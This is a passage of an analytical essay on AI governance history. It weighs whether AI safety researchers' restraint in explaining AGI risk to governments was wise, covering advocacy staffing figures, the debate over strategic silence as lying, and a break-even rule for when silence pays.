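It is harder to say how much of this unpreparedness came from the caution. The organiser of a volunteer information site said that the field's thinkers had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes discouraged outreach. But another participant recalled that in the early 2000s people usually imagined a clever programmer building AI in a basement, and public policy can do little about that. Neither mentioned fear of a race between governments.

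Researchers could have prepared policy without alerting governments to AGI, for example by drafting a licensing bill in 2018 and keeping it private. Those who thought it dangerous to alert officials had, if anything, more reason than others to prepare for the day officials found out. The lack of such drafts is therefore better evidence of poor foresight and a small workforce than of excessive secrecy.

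### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025 the head of a small advocacy group in Washington estimated how organisations working on AI governance in the United States divided their staff between research and advocacy. He used their websites and LinkedIn pages, and classified people mainly by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications and engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. His total was the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

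Outsiders cannot easily check the count because he did not publish the list. He feared that naming people would distract from his argument, since some organisations that worry about catastrophic risks try hard to look like ordinary think tanks.

He left out the ten people at his own group, which was running out of money. If all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out 64 researchers at three British organisations whose work seemed relevant to American policy. Including only these researchers would raise the ratio to 4.8.

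Job titles are a bigger problem, because a policy analyst who spends half the week briefing congressional staff counts entirely as a researcher. He tried to allow for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which still leaves almost three researchers per advocate. But if they spent a third of their time on it and did it as well as professionals, the two groups would be nearly the same size.

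The head of the French think tank who has written about self-censorship repeats the figure of 3.6 without measuring it independently, and wants the numbers to be at least equal. Both people who cite the figure run organisations that would benefit if donors agreed with them. Most of the large donors in AI safety had turned down the Washington group.

The argument behind the figure is that policy research does good mostly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are, and a small movement should put its people into advocacy rather than research. In his own meetings, officials seemed to lack basic information. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre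 is.

However, donors have a reason to prefer research. A useless paper wastes money, but clumsy advocacy could make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. The head of the French think tank answers that AI policy is already partisan and existing rules are flawed. That weakens the case for preferring research, but both problems could still get worse.

The ratio also describes 2025, after the caution had mostly ended, though earlier advice may have helped produce it. In 2017 Miles Brundage told newcomers to favour research over advocacy, and some who followed that advice would have been senior by 2025. But researchers also tend to found organisations that do research. Without a similar count from the 2010s, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

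### The charge of lying

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) accused much of the AI safety community of deceiving the public. Leahy and Alfour both worked at Conjecture, an AI company in London, and Gabriel Alfour later devised ControlAI's campaign. They had heard many people argue that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but was infeasible, so one should promote something feasible. These people reasoned that anyone who sounded extreme would lose influence over the feasible things, so it was better to keep quiet about the ideal while saying nothing strictly false.

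They called this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something untrue. They also said it hurt people who spoke frankly. When they argued that AGI development should stop, listeners told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. By keeping quiet, people who privately agreed made them look like a fringe.

Leahy and Alfour's immediate dispute was about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its systems become more capable, not about what anyone had told a government in the 2010s. But the practice they attacked was similar to that of cautious researchers, who had also discussed only the acceptable part of their concern.

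Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, wrote that many of the accused did not hold the belief they were supposedly hiding, because they thought measures short of a complete stop could bring the risk below the 10% that Leahy and Alfour had mentioned. He still agreed that people should state their views clearly, and thought it "sketchy" to avoid true statements in order to stay respectable and gain power. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected that most people would not call this kind of silence lying, and that accusations of bad faith make it nearly impossible to discuss anything.

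On the EA Forum, where the essay appears under the names of Leahy and Gabe, a reader argued by analogy that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they do not misstate their preference elsewhere. This seems right, and it justifies a good deal of ordinary politics, but it does not justify an evasive answer to a direct question.

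Another reader gave the example of a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that Altman had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked him about jobs. Altman talked about jobs. When Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". The reader thought he meant extinction and had avoided saying so. Altman was protecting a company, so the exchange is weak evidence about researchers, but it shows how vague language can leave a legislator less informed than the witness.

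Alfour defended the charge in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*. He defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This definition can include omissions and even honest mistakes about how a listener will understand something. He conceded that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding.

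Believers in information hazards would claim a similar exception. If telling a ministry about AGI would start a dangerous race, silence might be justified even if Alfour is right to call it lying. Critics who argue that the silence was wrong still have to show that the danger was small.

His definition also separates cases that his accusation treats as the same. A researcher who met officials to discuss driverless cars, and let them think that was the main worry, made them more wrong, while a researcher who never met an official did not. Brian Tomasik's idea of promoting international cooperation "without explaining why" might have misled officials in the same way, though he offered it only as a fallback. MIRI's 2016 letter to the White House left out the power claim, but it made clear that the institute was concerned about advanced AI.

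OliviaJ, a participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, used to make much the same complaint as Conjecture. After moving to Washington, OliviaJ had more sympathy for people working with the government and thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, but still agreed that people who hold back their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest.

It is unclear whether the silence lost the field much trust. The head of the Washington advocacy group argued that officials who believe an organisation is an ordinary security think tank have no special reason to call it in an AI emergency, while those who see through the disguise have no reason to trust it. The argument is good, but he gave no example of an official who had reacted this way. The critics in Politico had complained about concealed influence, but much of their hostility concerned money and ties to AI companies,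 which openness about AGI would not have removed. Any damage was limited, since more than 100 British lawmakers later supported ControlAI's blunt statement.

### Who explained AGI to governments

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that by working mostly behind the scenes, the field left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling. It cites Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, which has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one.

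These figures are good evidence of who lobbies most now, but they do not show who spoke first or that the researchers' silence gave anyone else more influence. Companies lobby because laws affect their profits, and they would have done so no matter how many AI safety researchers had met with the Commission.

The evidence about who reached governments first is mixed. Some researchers wrote to the White House about advanced AI in 2016, and others advised the British government before its 2021 strategy. But Hillary Clinton heard her warnings from technologists, and Altman testified to the Senate two months before the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell did. The national security commission focused mostly on AI in general, so it cannot have explained much about AGI.

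It is easier to defend the narrower claim that many American officials heard AI described as a contest with China before anyone told them why winning it might be dangerous. A commenter on Carrick Flynn's career advice had predicted something like this in 2017. More frankness from researchers would probably have helped some of those officials, but it might not have helped many, since the White House had listened politely to the long-term worry in 2016 and set it aside.

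Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement would drop the risk of extinction for causes that draw crowds, and would waste experts' credibility. His objection has some force against mass campaigns, but it hardly applies to having a few more researchers quietly explain AGI to civil servants, an option researchers passed up in the 2010s.

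Transformer also concedes that the fear of attracting attention "wasn't paranoid", because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. This is good evidence that publicity can create a competitor. But the competitor was a company, and anyone could buy Bostrom's book. Keeping quiet with governments did nothing to stop OpenAI, and it may have left governments less prepared to regulate such a company, which only they could do.

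### What else caught governments' attention

Delaying competition between states would be a gain, but governments had sources of information other than AI safety researchers. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, in China. That July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The match against Ke came too late to have prompted the plan, but the match against Lee, 16 months before its publication, could have influenced it.

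Neither event required researchers to approach a government, which suggests that states would have begun competing over AI whatever the field did. It is less clear that they would have focused on AGI. The Chinese plan treated AI broadly, as a source of industrial and national strength, and according to the commenter on Flynn's post, policymakers in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo.

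ChatGPT probably did more to make officials think about AGI, and some alignment researchers helped build it. *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher, gives the history. Researchers who worried about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Dario Amodei pushed to make OpenAI's language models larger, arguing in part that safety research needed more capable ones. Another project, WebGPT, let a model search the internet, supposedly to make it more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".

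Some of these researchers reasoned that progress now would leave less room for a sudden and more dangerous jump later. *What just happened?* calls this a rationalisation, because it can excuse speeding up almost anything. Christiano, who worked on human feedback, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversation. *What just happened?* doubts that, citing an OpenAI test in which people preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times larger trained without it.

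If the author is right, the field's own members did work that offset some of any time gained by keeping quiet around governments. Even if Christiano is right, silence could delay government interest only until a company released something impressive, and cautious researchers did not control when that happened.

### An illustrative break-even rule

A simple rule shows how much depends on what governments would have noticed for themselves. Let p be the probability that states would have recognised AGI's importance without being told. Silence prevents a race only in the remaining cases, and it gives up the good that early regulation would have done. It therefore pays only if:

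(1 − p) × harm of an induced race > good of early regulation

| Chance that states notice anyway (p) | How many times larger the race's harm must be than regulation's good |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody can measure the harm or the good precisely. Suppose a race would add ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. At p = 0.8, silence would be worth it only if early regulation would have reduced that risk by less than two points.

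The rule assumes that telling states would make them race, one of the three premises of the argument for silence. If a warning had only a one in five chance of starting a race, the harm at p = 0.8 would have to be 25 times the good. But the rule also assumes that officials who hear a warning will regulate well. If the chance of that is also one in five, the two corrections cancel out and the required ratio returns to five. Officials who ignore a warning are equally unlikely to start a race or pass a law.

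The verdict changes if silence delays a race instead of preventing it. If states were certain to notice eventually, p would be 1, and by the simple rule silence could never pay. That ignores the value of extra time. Suppose that delay avoids a share s of the race's harm whenever states find out for themselves. Silence then pays if:

[(1 − p) + p × s] × harm of an induced race > good of early regulation

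At p = 0.8, a delay that avoids a quarter of the race's harm lowers the required ratio of that harm to regulation's good from 5 to 2.5. With the same delay, silence would be the better choice even if discovery were certain, provided the harm were more than four times the good.

Governments that notice AGI late can still regulate it, which further strengthens the case for silence. If late regulation does half as much good as early regulation, less is lost by staying silent than the rule assumes, and the ratio at p = 0.8 falls to 1.5. But regulators may need years to hire experts and negotiate inspections, and if AGI arrives before they finish, late regulation could be almost worthless. A race that starts late may also be more frantic because AGI looks closer, so delaying it may avoid little harm. If late regulation does no good and delay avoids no harm, the ratio returns to five.

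Delay also helps more if people use the time well. MIRI spent several of those years on a research programme that Nate Soares judged by the end of 2020 to have largely failed. Drafting laws would have taken less effort, but according to the 2023 discussion, people did little of it.

### How people later judged their own restraint

Some participants in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* stood by what they had done. The researcher at an AI company had planned to talk in detail with individuals and advise people making important decisions, and thought this had gone "pretty well", though the public would see little evidence of it. Another was glad the community had not produced more popular material. Many members liked to add exotic theories about consciousness and decision-making to the basic case, and this person thought those theories would have made it less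 persuasive.

*You aren't in charge of the Overton window* is more critical. Its author admits to having blurred the difference between a global catastrophe and extinction, and says that for years many people in effective altruism thought AI might end humanity but avoided saying so plainly, hoping to build credibility first. Then the technology itself made the public interested almost overnight. By the author's account, the years of patience had not changed what the public would accept. They had only shifted the movement's public language away from what many members believed, which left them less ready to speak plainly when it mattered.

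The author's explanation is that nobody can predict how a statement will change public opinion several steps later, because friends, opponents and journalists all react to it and to one another. A plan to wait for a better moment is also impossible to disprove, because someone can always say the moment has not come.

This is a strong argument against elaborate strategies, but it also means that critics of the caution cannot be too confident, since they cannot know how an early, blunt campaign would have gone. The author largely accepts this and describes the account as the kind of after-the-fact story that the essay warns against. The author also thinks that most of the effort to build credibility seems to have helped, and that some mild public statements were sincere, because people in the movement disagreed about the danger more than outsiders realised.

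More recently, the French think tank removed a detailed explanation of the risks from campaign material calling for international limits on AI. Its head now thinks it should have pushed harder to explain them.

*What just happened?* expresses the strongest regret. While writing it, its author reread an old post about the community's unwillingness to criticise AI companies and found that they had voted strongly against it, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI. The author was "viscerally horrified" by how sycophantic that now looked, though this regret is about deference to a company rather than silence towards governments.
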